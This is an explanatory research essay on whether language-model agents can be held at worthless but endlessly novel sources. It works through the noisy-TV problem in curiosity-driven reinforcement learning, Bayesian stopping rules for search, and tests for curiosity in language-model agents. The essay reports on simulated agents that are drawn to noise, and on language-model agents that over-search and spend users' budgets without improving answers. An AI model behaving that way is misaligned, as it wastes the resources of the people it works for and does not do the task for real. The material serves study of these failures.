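# Whether language-model agents can be captured by endlessly novel but worthless information sources

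## What capture would be, and when a search should end

A language-model agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a web search, reads the result and chooses its next action, until it gives an answer. Suppose a user asks an agent how many seats a small-town cinema had when it opened in 1911. The only record is a ledger that nobody has scanned, so the answer is not online. The agent's search turns up a local-history site where a program writes a new page for every click. Each page has its own streets, shopkeepers and dates, and twenty links to further pages. None of the pages will ever contain the seat count. The agent cannot know this at the start, and at every step it has to choose between clicking again and answering.

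A language-model agent could keep clicking through worthless pages for a very long time, conceivably because the pages are new. Some simulated learning agents that were rewarded for surprise stayed in front of a television showing random images, which researchers call the noisy-TV problem. But an agent can also waste an afternoon on a bad website without being attracted to novelty, and a record of ninety clicks would look much the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires definitions and a standard for how long a sensible agent would have stayed.

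### How the agent works

In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs its tool calls, keeps its history and can set limits. They read the source code of eleven coding agents. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of code that run a loop around a single command-line tool, with one limit on cost and one on steps. The loop goes back to ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between writing out its reasoning and acting.

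In a run on the cinema question, the harness first sends the model the user's question and a description of the tools. The model writes some reasoning and then a request, such as a search for the cinema's name. The model has no direct access to the web, so the harness carries out the search, appends the results to the history and sends the whole history back. The model then writes its next request.

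The run ends when the model stops or when the harness cuts it off. The model stops by writing a final answer or by abstaining, which means saying that it cannot find an answer. The harness cuts the run off when the budget runs out, which is the number of actions, tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) or dollars that the agent may use on the task. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists when execution may stop among the things a harness controls, along with what the model sees and which tools it may call.

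Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together. If a run stops after forty clicks because the harness allows only forty, the log does not show whether the model would have stopped at forty-one or four thousand, and a limit of six would have hidden the problem altogether.

### What a fresh page adds

A source is anything the agent can query repeatedly, such as a search tool, a website or a feed. A result from it is useless if it does not improve the agent's chance of completing its task, however new it is. "New" can mean different things. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, name novelty, surprise and information gain as internal signals that can reward exploration, and note that each leads to a different way of exploring. On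 the cinema site, these signals soon differ.

Novelty is how rarely the agent has met something like this page before. For an experiment with eleven possible states, *Novelty is not surprise* calculates a state's frequency by adding one to the number of times the agent has met it, then dividing by the total number of encounters plus eleven. Novelty falls as this frequency rises, so a state met five times in 500 steps is more novel than one met five times in five. Every page on the site has a count of zero, so novelty rises slightly with each click as the total grows.

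All of this depends on what counts as the same thing. The text of the hundredth page is new, but the agent has already read 99 other pages of invented local history. A language model can describe the page as new text or as another page of the same kind, and nobody can tell from the site alone which description governs what the agent does.

Surprise is how badly the agent predicted the observation. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, draw the line between the two by mechanism: novelty requires a comparison with memory, surprise a comparison with an expectation. A familiar thing in an unexpected place is surprising without being novel. The common measure is the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what it then saw. If the site's program picks each shopkeeper's surname at random from a list of 1,024, even a perfect predictor incurs ten bits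 of surprise per name, on the first page and on the ten-thousandth. (Usage varies a lot. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, found 18 mathematical definitions and sorted them into four kinds, one of which is really a measure of information gain.)

Information gain is how much an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about its world. A standard version, which Barto and colleagues credit to Itti and Baldi, measures the distance between the agent's beliefs before and after the observation. The first few pages of the site provide a lot of information gain, since the agent learns from them that a program is making up the text. Later pages provide less and less. But information on any subject counts, so an agent could keep estimating which surnames the program uses most, and gain a little information with each click, without getting any closer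 to the cinema.

Learning progress is how fast the agent's predictions are improving. It is high while the agent learns the layout of the pages, then drops to zero because the agent's poor predictions of the surnames cannot improve. Barto and colleagues describe an early proposal by Schmidhuber and others for a curiosity reward based on learning progress. The reward steers a program away from places where the program is "bored", either because it has learned all there is or because there was never any regularity to learn.

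The value of information is the only one of the five that refers to the task. It is the expected improvement in the task's outcome from one more observation, before subtracting the time or other resources needed to get it. A page that overturned every belief the agent held about the town's bakers would have no value for the cinema question. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use this quantity to let agents choose between acting on a vague request and asking the user to clarify. The agents weigh the expected gain from a question against the bother to the user. Across four kinds of task, this matched or beat the best hand-tuned thresholds.

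By the hundredth click, the site scores as high as ever on novelty and surprise, low on information gain, and close to zero on learning progress and value of information. If the content of its pages keeps an agent on the site, the cause is probably novelty and surprise.

### Three failures that look alike in a log

Suppose the log shows ninety clicks on the site and no answer. The agent may be in a repetition loop, where it keeps issuing the same or an equivalent call, such as opening the same link or running the same search with a comma moved. On most sources the results repeat too, so novelty cannot explain the loop. This is also the easiest of the failures to detect, because a short program can compare each call with the ones before it.

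Another is over-searching: the agent keeps searching, often with new queries, after further searches have stopped improving the result, so its log looks diligent. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) start from earlier findings of this kind and ask which step goes wrong. The agent might misjudge the results, judge them correctly but still expect more searching to help, or get both right and fail to act on them. An agent might also keep searching because nobody told it that it may answer from memory. None of these explanations depends on the source attracting the agent, which would behave the same way with a dull source.

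An agent is captured if novelty keeps it at a useless source after it would have left an equally useless but less novel one. Because this definition depends on what the agent would have done otherwise, a single log can't establish capture. The test requires a second site that is just as useless and uses the same resources per click, but has only a small stock of pages that repeat. If the agent leaves both sites after forty clicks, it has trouble stopping regardless of novelty. If it leaves the repetitive site after forty clicks and the novel one after sixty, and novelty is the only difference between them, then capture accounts for the extra twenty.

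In that case, the forty clicks on the dull site still need explaining. Some will be over-searching, but not all, because a sensible agent would also have tried the site a few times before giving up. At least in simple cases, there is a definite number of times it should try.

### The price of one more look

An agent should search again only while the expected gain exceeds the penalty for searching. For example, a source might work with probability 0.7. A working source still returns a useless result half the time, and a broken one always does. The agent answers correctly with probability 0.4 without help and 0.9 after one useful result, and further results add nothing. A correct answer scores 1 and each query deducts 0.05, the same penalty that Zhang and colleagues put into one of their prompts.

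Before the first query, the chance of a useful result is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. A useful result is worth 0.5, so the expected gain is 0.175, well above the price. If the result is useless, the source may be working, with a joint probability of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, or broken, with a joint probability of 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. The probability that the source works therefore falls from 0.7 to 0.35 / 0.65, or about 0.54. Each further useless result lowers it again, and after k of them it is 0.7 × 0.5^k / (0.7 × 0.5^k + 0.3).

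| Useless results so far | Chance that the source works | Chance that the next result is useful | Expected gain from one more query | Worth 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.175 | yes |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.135 | yes |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.092 | yes |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.056 | just |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.032 | no |

The agent should stop after the fourth useless result and answer as best it can. Another search breaks even when the next result has a 0.1 chance of being useful, because 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

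On a source that was broken all along, this policy loses 0.20 on queries and gains nothing. That loss is not a mistake because, as Zhang and colleagues put it, one useless result is weak evidence that a source has failed, and an agent that left at the first one would give up on every source that was about to help. Stopping after the fourth useless result leaves the agent with an average of 0.603 across working and broken sources, after deducting its queries, compared with 0.4 for not searching at all.

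The exact stopping point hardly matters. Stopping after three useless results yields 0.600 and stopping after five yields 0.596, so anyone grading an agent need not worry much about which it did. But once the budget reaches nineteen queries, an agent that stops only when it finds something useful or exhausts its budget does worse than one that never searches, and with a budget of fifty its expected return is below zero.

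When an agent should stop depends on its starting assumptions. An agent whose initial trust in the source was 0.95 instead of 0.7 would be right to keep searching until the seventh useless result. So a long search alone is poor evidence of irrationality, let alone capture.

### Why one step ahead is enough

The table compares stopping now with making one more query and then stopping. That looks short-sighted, because a query that isn't worth making on its own might lead to later ones that are. In general, a searcher has to plan for every sequence of results that could follow. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a textbook chapter on optimal stopping, notes that with ten possible values per observation and twenty steps, the full calculation is already too large for a computer.

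The shortcut works in what Chow and Robbins (1961) called the monotone case. A problem is monotone if, once looking one step ahead favors stopping, it favors stopping at every later step, whatever the searcher observes in between. The example is monotone because another useless result only lowers the chance that the next one is useful, and a useful result ends the search. The proof works backwards from the last query the budget allows. If that query isn't worth making, the one before it would have to be worth making for its own result alone, and it isn't. The same argument applies to each earlier query, back to the present step.

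In some searches, looking only one step ahead makes the searcher stop too soon. The chapter gives an example in which the payoff is 1 for stopping at once, 0 after one step, 2 after two steps and 0 from then on. A searcher looking one step ahead takes the 1 and misses the 2. Research tasks have the same structure when two documents are worthless separately but decisive together. If the problem has an optimal rule, though, any decision to continue based on correct one-step reasoning is right, so an agent that reasoned this way might stop too soon but would never continue too long.

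Sources that can recover change the calculation more. If a broken source has some fixed chance of recovering between queries, the chance that the next result is useful levels off at the recovery rate instead of falling towards zero. With the values assumed above, a source that recovers more than one time in ten would be worth querying for as long as the budget lasts. Zhang and colleagues include recovering sources in their experiments partly for this reason, so that neither always leaving nor never leaving is the right policy. They also point out that the agent should track the current run of useless results rather than the total, since a recovery resets the run.

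### Where the rule comes from

Stopping rules of this kind go back to the statistician Abraham Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). It set out a method in which the results determine the number of observations, which classical tests fixed in advance. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Sequential analysis* works through a version in which each observation adds a fixed amount to the tester's loss. The tester updates the probability of a hypothesis after each observation and continues while that probability lies between two thresholds. For error rates of 3% or less, this test needs about half as many observations on average as the best fixed-size test. An agent on the cinema site is in effect testing whether the site works, and with the numbers above, it should give up when the probability that the site works falls to 0.2.

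Wald's tester has one stream of data, but an agent usually has several sources to choose from. The economist Martin Weitzman solved a version of this problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). He imagined closed boxes, each with its own opening fee and its own distribution of possible prizes, from which the searcher may keep only the best prize found. He gave every box a reservation price, which is the size of a prize in hand that would make the searcher indifferent between keeping it and paying to open that box. The optimal policy is to open the box with the highest reservation price next, and to stop once the best prize in hand beats the reservation price of every closed box. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey, calls it surprising that such a simple policy is optimal, given that each reservation price depends only on its own box.

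For a box that contains either a prize R, with probability p, or nothing, the reservation price is R − c/p, where c is the fee. In the worked example, R is the 0.9 chance of success that follows a useful result, so the next query has a reservation price of 0.46 after three useless results and 0.11 after four. The agent already has a 0.4 chance of success from what it knows, so it stops after the fourth useless result, as it did in the original calculation.

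Weitzman's proof assumes that opening one box reveals nothing about the others, so it does not strictly cover repeated queries to one site. He also warned that the rule "does not readily generalize". The result here depends on the monotone argument instead. Ecologists have a related rule, the marginal value theorem, for when an animal should leave a patch of food.

An agent that goes first to an obscure and unpredictable source may be following good search theory rather than being captured, as one of Weitzman's results shows. He compared a safe project, certain to save at least 55 and perhaps 100, with a long shot that saved 240 one time in five and otherwise nothing. The safe project was cheaper, quicker and worth more on average, but the best plan tried the long shot first because a success there would end the search. "Low-probability high-payoff situations should be prime candidates for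 early investigation," he concluded. This reasoning applies only when the results might vary in how useful they are, not just in details such as shopkeepers' surnames.

Recent work on language-model agents uses the same logic. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers an agent that can either search for a missing fact or pay a human to supply it. The best policy sets two thresholds on the number of failed searches, one that applies before the agent asks and one that applies while it waits for the reply. Another search is worth running only if it is likely enough to save the fee and the wait. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a simpler rule during training. When the usefulness of the results has stayed below a threshold for several searches in a row, the system inserts an instruction to stop searching.

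### Where novelty could still get in

The calculation in the worked example uses how far to trust the source at the start, how often a working source returns nothing useful, what a useful result is worth and what a query costs. It doesn't use how new the results are, so the agent should still leave after the fourth page even if the site's program had ten million surnames to draw on instead of 1,024. For capture to happen, novelty has to affect the agent's behaviour in some way outside this calculation, and it can do so in two fairly different ways.

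The agent might value novelty for itself. Suppose each new page earns a small bonus on top of whatever it contributes to the task. A bonus of 0.02 only makes the agent leave after the fifth useless page instead of the fourth. A bonus of 0.05 fully offsets what the agent loses by clicking, so it never leaves, however hopeless the search becomes. If the site repeated its pages, the bonus would wear off and the agent would leave. Designers of simulated agents have often deliberately added such a term, called an exploration bonus, which gives extra reward in training for reaching novel, surprising or informative states. An outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right, contains no such term. An agent trained on one might still value novelty, since it might have picked up the habit elsewhere, for instance from the text that the model learned from.

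The other route to capture is a wrong idea of how sources fail, which can trap an agent that has no taste for novelty. Suppose the agent assumes that a broken site would show the same error page half the time and something fresh the other half. A working site also produces a fresh but useless page half the time. A fresh useless page is then equally likely from either kind of site, so it isn't evidence of a fault. The agent's trust stays at 0.7, and the next click always looks worth 0.175. If the agent instead assumes that a broken site shows something fresh six times in ten, it leaves after the thirteenth useless page. It would leave immediately if a site served the same page twice.

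This agent meets the definition of capture, and its reasoning at each step is sound. Even the assumption is reasonable for tools that fail by repeating the same error message. But Zhang and colleagues note that tools often fail silently, as when a stale search index still returns text. The cinema site is an extreme case of this.

The two routes to capture need different remedies. Telling the agent that a program writes every page, regardless of what the visitor is looking for, would correct the mistaken inference and get the agent to leave. It would not counteract a bonus for novelty, because the next page would still be new.

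## Simulated agents rewarded for curiosity

Researchers have rewarded simulated agents for seeking novelty since at least 1991, and random noise caused problems almost immediately. These agents are the clearest cases of capture because their novelty bonus is written in code, so researchers know exactly what the agents are rewarded for and can change the bonus and rerun the agents.

### Rewards too rare to find by chance

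The agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat the ones that led to reward. This works badly when rewards are rare. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) put an agent in a nine-room map from the video game Doom. It earned a reward of 1 for finding a vest and nothing for anything else. Even a perfect player needed about 350 steps to reach the vest from the farthest room. An agent pressing keys at random will almost never get there, and until it does, training has nothing to reinforce.

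An exploration bonus rewards the agent for exploration itself. Training maximizes the total reward r = e + βi, where e is the task reward, i is the bonus and β is the bonus's weight.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested a curiosity bonus in another nine-room maze. An agent rewarded only at the goal never found it, while agents that also received the bonus typically learned to reach it every time. They also trained agents on 48 Atari games using only the bonus, without access to the score. The better of two versions outscored random play in 75% of the games. They attribute this to designers laying out games so that players who make progress keep meeting new things, a link between progress and novelty that need not exist on a website that generates filler.

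### How the bonus is calculated

The simplest novelty bonus equals 1/n or 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited its current state. Camera images hardly ever repeat exactly, so n would nearly always be 1. Some methods therefore use a "pseudo-count", an estimate of how often the agent has seen something similar.

Pathak and colleagues paid for surprise instead. They didn't want to pay for surprise at individual pixels, because an agent watching leaves in a breeze would never learn to predict each leaf and would stay curious about them for ever. So they trained a network to turn each image into a list of numbers, its features φ, from which the network had to work out which action the agent had just taken. The leaves are no help with this, so the features tend to leave them out. Another network predicts the next features from the current ones and the action, and the bonus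 is the size of its mistake:

i = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here φ(s′) is the actual features of the next state, φ̂(s′) is the prediction of those features, and η is a scaling constant. The bars denote the sum of the squared differences. Pathak and colleagues expected their agent to earn no reward for reaching inherently unpredictable states.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to reward novelty without counting visits to each state. One network, with fixed random weights, turns each observation x into a list of meaningless numbers, f(x). A second network learns to predict those numbers from the observations the agent encounters, and the agent's bonus is the squared prediction error, ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖². The error is small for observations similar to those the agent has often seen and large for unfamiliar ones.

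### Why a random screen never stops paying

To see what goes wrong with the surprise bonus, suppose the agent can flip a fair coin. Write tails as 0 and heads as 1, drop the scaling constant, and let the network predict q. Its squared error is q² after tails and (1 − q)² after heads, which averages 1/4 + (q − 1/2)². Training moves q to 1/2, which minimizes the error, and the bonus settles at 1/4. In a corridor where each step always leads to the same view, the error starts high and training brings it down to zero. Eventually only the coin still gives a bonus, so training steers the agent to it.

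Measuring surprise by the negative logarithm of the probability gives the same result. With a perfect model of the environment, the average bonus equals the entropy of the outcome, which is one bit for the coin. A screen of random pixels is equivalent to thousands of coins flipped at once. Burda and colleagues point out that orderly events will be just as unpredictable, and will earn the same kind of bonus, if the learner is too weak or sees too little of its surroundings.

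The coin is worth more than the task if β is large enough. If each step of delay makes a reward count for 1% less, a bonus of 1/4 on every step forever is worth 25, compared with 1 for reaching a goal that ends the run, so the coin is worth more when β is above 0.04. But this comparison only matters once the agent has found the goal. Before that, e is zero everywhere the agent has been, and any positive β makes the coin better than a familiar corridor.

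### The television in the maze

Burda and colleagues did not see this effect in their games, so they built the thought experiment that gave the noisy-TV problem its name. They put a television in the nine-room maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. The television drastically slowed learning, but in long enough runs some agents still ended up reaching the goal consistently, probably because they eventually stumbled on it and the task reward could then compete with the television.

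One of the agents in this test used Pathak's features, which were supposed to leave out irrelevant noise. They failed to do so because they keep whatever helps to identify the agent's last action, and a sudden change of picture is excellent evidence that the agent pressed the button on the remote control.

*How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022) reports an unintended trap of this kind in the Atari game Bank Heist. The player drives around mazes robbing banks, and can leave a maze through the side of the screen. Each time the player leaves or enters a maze, the banks move to new random places. An agent with Pathak's bonus explored at first, then settled into driving in and out of the maze endlessly, dropping dynamite. It could not predict where the banks would reappear or when the dynamite would explode.

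They also ran an experiment close to the test for capture that compares two equally useless sources. It used MiniGrid, a simple world of rooms and doors, with a "done" action that did nothing in their setup. In a second version, the same action filled about half of the agent's next view with random values, which were new but just as useless. The noise captured the agent with a prediction-error bonus, which explored well when the action did nothing but visited far fewer states when the action produced noise.

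### Bonuses that pay for novelty

Random network distillation should be immune to capture by random sources. It trains one network to predict the output of a second, fixed network, which always produces the same numbers for the same picture, so there is nothing random to predict. The argument holds for a coin, because the network soon learns both faces. A counting bonus also wears off. If the bonus is 1/√n, where n is the number of times that face has come up, the bonuses for the first 10,000 flips total about 280, and the last is about 0.014.

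By contrast, if a television shows 10,000 different pictures and each counts as a new state, the counting bonus totals 10,000, and the last picture adds as much as the first. Random network distillation gives a smaller total, and how much smaller depends on how well the network's training on old pictures carries over to new ones. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that it did not carry over well enough. Random network distillation explored poorly in MiniGrid with the noise on, and a "television" that they added to Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders also captured its agents. The researchers suggest that such methods fail when the trap contains many new states. The invented pages on the cinema site are more like the television than the coin in this respect.

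*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this attraction affects performance on a task. The agents started in one corner of a four-room maze, with the goal in the opposite corner. In one of the other rooms, an extra coordinate took a new random value at every step. One agent received a reward for reaching the goal plus random network distillation's bonus. The other had no exploration bonus and headed for states that resembled its goal.

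The agent with the novelty bonus spent roughly two to four times as much of its time in the noisy room, and this continued after it had found the goal. Its success rate was 90% without the noise and fell by about 11% with it, while the goal-directed agent's fell by about 8% from 98%. Success rates alone would therefore have shown little sign of the capture.

### Subtracting the noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues' own remedy is to have the agent predict how wrong its predictions will be. Their "aleatoric mapping agents" predict both the next state and its variance, which is the spread to be expected from randomness alone. The bonus is the squared error minus the predicted variance, with a weight η on the variance:

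i = ‖s′ − μ̂‖² − η · Tr(Σ̂)

Here μ̂ is the predicted state and Tr(Σ̂) is the sum of the predicted variances. For the coin, the error and the variance are both 1/4, so the bonus is zero when η = 1.

The first test used pairs of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 was always followed by the same image, and an image of a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. An ordinary prediction-error bonus stayed high for the random pairs, while the new bonus eventually became similar for both kinds of pair. In MiniGrid, the noise hardly affected the new agents. In Mario and Space Invaders, they did much better than the alternatives when the television was available.

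The method requires careful tuning of a parameter that controls how much of its error the network attributes to randomness, with higher values meaning less. In MiniGrid, with the parameter at 0.1, an agent found 100 new states without the noise and 92 with it. At 1, it found 85 without the noise and 5 with it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues also warn that the variance estimates may be unreliable in unfamiliar territory, which is where an exploring agent spends its time.

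Another approach trains several predictors and uses the variance between their predictions as the reward. For a fair coin flip, the predictors all converge on a probability of 1/2, so the reward disappears. Agents trained this way handled the noise in MiniGrid, but in Mario they did considerably worse when the television showed random pixels than when it showed photographs.

### Paying for progress

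An older idea is to reward agents for learning progress. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) gives two cautionary examples: a dark room, where everything is predictable, and a screen of white noise, which is entirely unpredictable. An agent rewarded for learning progress receives no reward in either.

Pathak and colleagues knew of the idea but wrote in 2017 that nobody had a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, offer one, called Learning Progress Monitoring. A network predicts the next observation, and ε is the logarithm of its mean squared error. A second network estimates what this logarithm would have been before the latest round of training. The bonus is the difference:

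i = E[ε before] − ε now

For the coin, the error is 1/4 before and after, so the bonus is zero. Under simplifying assumptions about the noise, Hou and colleagues prove that the bonus is at least proportional to the information gained, and that one is zero exactly when the other is. They call the bonus a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the inequality doesn't establish that the bonus always rises with information gain.

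On the handwritten digits, this bonus fell to zero for both kinds of pair after about 150 steps. The aleatoric mapping agent's bonus took about 400 steps to do so, and for part of that time it was higher for the random pairs. A bonus based on how much each image differed from earlier ones stayed higher for the random pairs throughout.

Hou and colleagues then tested agents in a three-room 3D maze with 2,176 states to visit and no reward except the bonus. Their agent reached 1,434 states when the middle room had a wall of flickering pixels and 1,340 when standing still brought up a random photograph, the most of any agent in both cases. Without noise, a rival agent reached slightly more states, 1,276 against about 1,269.

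The trade-off is bigger in a test where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. The noisy version has an extra control that replaces what the agent sees with random values.

| Bonus | States covered without noise | States covered with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 77% | 67% |
| Disagreement between predictors | 91% | 61% |
| Random network distillation | 46% | 28% |
| Aleatoric mapping agent | 33% | 13% |
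| Prediction error in Pathak's features | 91% | 13% |

Learning Progress Monitoring's performance fell the least when noise was added, but it was well behind the leaders without noise. With five runs per method and a wide spread between runs, its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is too small to be sure of. The drop from 91% to 13% for the bonus based on Pathak's features is not in doubt.

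### Paying for information

A more exact fix comes from theoretical work on knowledge-seeking agents, whose only goal is to find out what kind of world they are in. Such an agent starts with a set of possible worlds, each with a probability, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule after every observation.

An early knowledge-seeking agent, which Laurent Orseau helped design, sought surprise. In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, he said that the agent worked only in deterministic worlds. In other worlds, it might mistake noise for information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever". Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter replaced surprise with information gain in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013). They showed that the new agent doesn't count noise as information, and that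 it learns to predict the consequences even of actions it never takes.

Expected surprise has two parts:

expected surprise = expected information gain + noise

The noise is the uncertainty about the next observation that would remain if the agent already knew which world it was in. A deterministic world has no noise, so the surprise-seeking and information-seeking agents coincide there, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes. When the agent knows a coin is fair, all of the surprise from flipping it is noise. If the agent instead starts out considering every bias equally likely, the first flip gives it about 0.28 bits of information about the bias. After fifty heads and fifty tails, the next flip gives it about 0.007 bits.

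*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes an imaginary machine that makes an agent choose between noise and information. The machine has a display and an alarm that will ring once or never. At the start, the agent can either find out whether the alarm will ever ring, which makes the display go dark, or keep the display on. The display shows random digits and colours, generated by a rule the agent already knows. An agent that maximizes surprise always keeps the display on, as does one that maximizes a counting bonus over 64 steps or more. An agent that maximizes information gain over any fixed number of steps finds out about the alarm.

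An agent rewarded for the total absolute change in its probabilities, rather than for information gain, can prefer a source that tells it less. Viteri and colleagues compare a source that reveals four unknown bits at once with one that reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. The first changes the agent's probabilities by a total of 1.875 and the second by 3, so the agent prefers the second. Information gain ranks them correctly, at 4 bits for the first and 3 bits for the second. Under the flawed measure, a website would earn more reward by spreading a few facts over many pages.

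Real learning programs can only estimate their information gain. In *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025), information gain worked well in deterministic simulations but had trouble in random ones, where a reward for control over the environment did better. But rewarding control doesn't always solve the problem. On the alarm machine, it also draws the agent to the display, because pressing the buttons changes the digits.

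### A coin, a pattern and a list of facts

These repairs all concern noise, but an endless source can also be accurate. For example, an online register could list, one page at a time, the surname of the owner of every house in a distant country where 1,024 surnames are equally common. Every entry would be correct, but none would have anything to do with a cinema in 1911. The table compares this register with a fair coin and a lamp that repeats red, red, green.

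| Source | Surprise | Novelty | Information gain | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 bit per flip for ever | wears off | wears off | wears off |
| Repeating lamp | wears off | wears off | wears off | wears off |
| Endless register | 10 bits per page | never wears off | 10 bits per page | depends on the facts |

The lamp traps no agents, and the coin traps only those rewarded for surprise. But an information-seeking agent receives a reward of ten bits every time it visits the register of house owners. None of that reward comes from noise, because an agent that knew everything about the world would know every entry in advance. Robustness to noise therefore doesn't protect an agent against trivia. Orseau and colleagues' abstract gives the agent's goal as gathering "as much information about the unknown world as possible", which includes information about who owns the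 houses.

A Bayesian agent that starts by giving the true world some positive probability can't gain ten bits from every page forever, because each page would multiply that probability by 1,024 and a probability can't exceed 1. But an agent that started with a probability of one in 2^1,000,000 could still read 100,000 pages before reaching that limit.

Learning progress is harder to classify. The surnames follow no pattern, so reading a thousand of them doesn't help to predict the next, and a bonus like Hou and colleagues' would soon fall to zero. The agent would then avoid the register, because the bonus treats unpredictable facts the same as noise. But suppose the register listed the timetables of small railways, each with its own regular intervals. The agent would learn one timetable and move on to the next. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation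 (1990–2010)*, describes a nearly identical case. Blue boxes contain white noise and every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn, so the agent learns to keep opening red boxes. Schmidhuber offers this as an example of curiosity working properly, and it is for an agent with no other task, but an endless supply of red boxes would distract an agent that has a question to answer.

The only difference between noise and trivia can be whether the information is saved. If the program behind the cinema site generates a new page at every click without saving it, the shopkeepers' names are noise. Saving each page at a permanent address makes the name on page 7,431 a fact about the world, which gives an information-seeking agent a reason to read it. A visitor would have to return to a page to notice the difference.

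### A bonus that depends on the task

An agent can avoid being captured by the register only if its bonus depends on the task, as the value of information does. An agent rewarded only for information about the seat count would get no reward for learning about house owners or railways.

Bastankhah and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles the register. They added a third dimension to their maze, along which the agent could move freely. Nothing in it was random, and the agent didn't need to explore it because the start and the goal were both at height zero. The agent with the novelty bonus covered about 65% of the 1,331 cells, and the goal-directed agent about 40%. The goal-directed agent didn't simply explore less in general, since it had covered more of the ordinary flat maze than the agent with the novelty bonus, 90% against 82%. Pathak's features wouldn't prevent the extra exploration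 here, since the agent controls its own height.

However, the agent has to know what is relevant. In the Doom map, it doesn't know which corridor leads to the vest, and exploration bonuses exist because agents lack such knowledge. The goal-directed agent relies on a learned sense of what resembles its goal, which can be wrong. When Bastankhah and colleagues altered the agent's internal representation of one patch of the maze to match the goal, the agent kept making detours to the patch, even on runs where it reached the real goal. A site full of local history could similarly mislead an agent looking for a cinema.

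Judging information by its relevance also does not show an agent when to give up. Bastankhah and colleagues gave a simplified version of the goal-directed agent a goal that was not in the maze. The agent explored every room, gradually ruled them all out, and then wandered at random indefinitely. It was no longer drawn to novelty, but it had no action for signalling that the goal could not be found.

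Researchers gave all the captured agents in these experiments a curiosity bonus, and the agents learned to seek out noise through training that continued as they explored. A language-model agent normally runs with fixed weights, and its training may not have included such a bonus, though some researchers have added one. The simulations show which rewards lead to capture, and by which kind of source. Experiments on language models are needed to find out whether they have acquired anything like such a reward.

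## Whether language-model agents seek novelty at all

Few experiments have directly tested whether language-model agents seek novelty, and one group of researchers argues that current agents are not curious at all.

### The argument from fixed weights

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026) argues that today's agents explore by chance. Schmidhuber, a co-author, was an early proponent of rewarding learning progress. The paper's first premise is that a model's weights do not change while the agent works. The model is a fixed function that turns the text in its context window (the history that the harness sends it) into probabilities for the next token.

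The second premise is about what people call exploration in language models. A developer can raise the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choice of words more random. The developer can also have the model write several answers and keep the best, or give it documents to read. These methods change the model's input or how its output is sampled, but not the function the model computes. On this view, the agent interacts with its environment without updating a model of it.

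The third premise of Amayuelas and colleagues is that a curious agent, in the traditional reinforcement-learning sense, predicts its environment, improves its predictions by observing, and picks actions that it expects to improve them further. Their last premise is that language-model agents don't pick actions this way, because they respond to the task and to whatever is in the context. They give the example of an agent studying a new material. An agent that explores by sampling generates many hypotheses and tests them in arbitrary order, whereas a curious agent works out what each rival hypothesis predicts and runs the experiment it expects to learn most from.

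They turn this into four conditions for a curious agent and a fifth for one with no assigned question. They propose behavioural tests for the first four.

| Condition | Proposed test |
|---|---|
| The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions | It makes a prediction before acting, and researchers score it against the result |
| Its predictions improve during the run because of what it observes | Its errors fall by more than those of an agent that did not get the observations |
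| It chooses actions for what they would teach it | Between actions of similar value to the task, it prefers the more informative one, until researchers remove the curiosity signal |
| It keeps the improvement beyond the context window | Its accuracy survives clearing the context, but not clearing its stored memory as well |
| It decides for itself what to investigate | None |

A few experimental systems already meet the first four. Amayuelas and colleagues describe one called WorldLLM, which keeps a list of plain-language hypotheses about how its environment responds, and chooses actions using a curiosity reward. It worked best when rewarded for prediction error, and did worse when rewarded for learning progress because progress was hard to estimate. Prediction error is also the reward that kept simulated agents in front of the television, so a more curious language-model agent could easily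 be more vulnerable.

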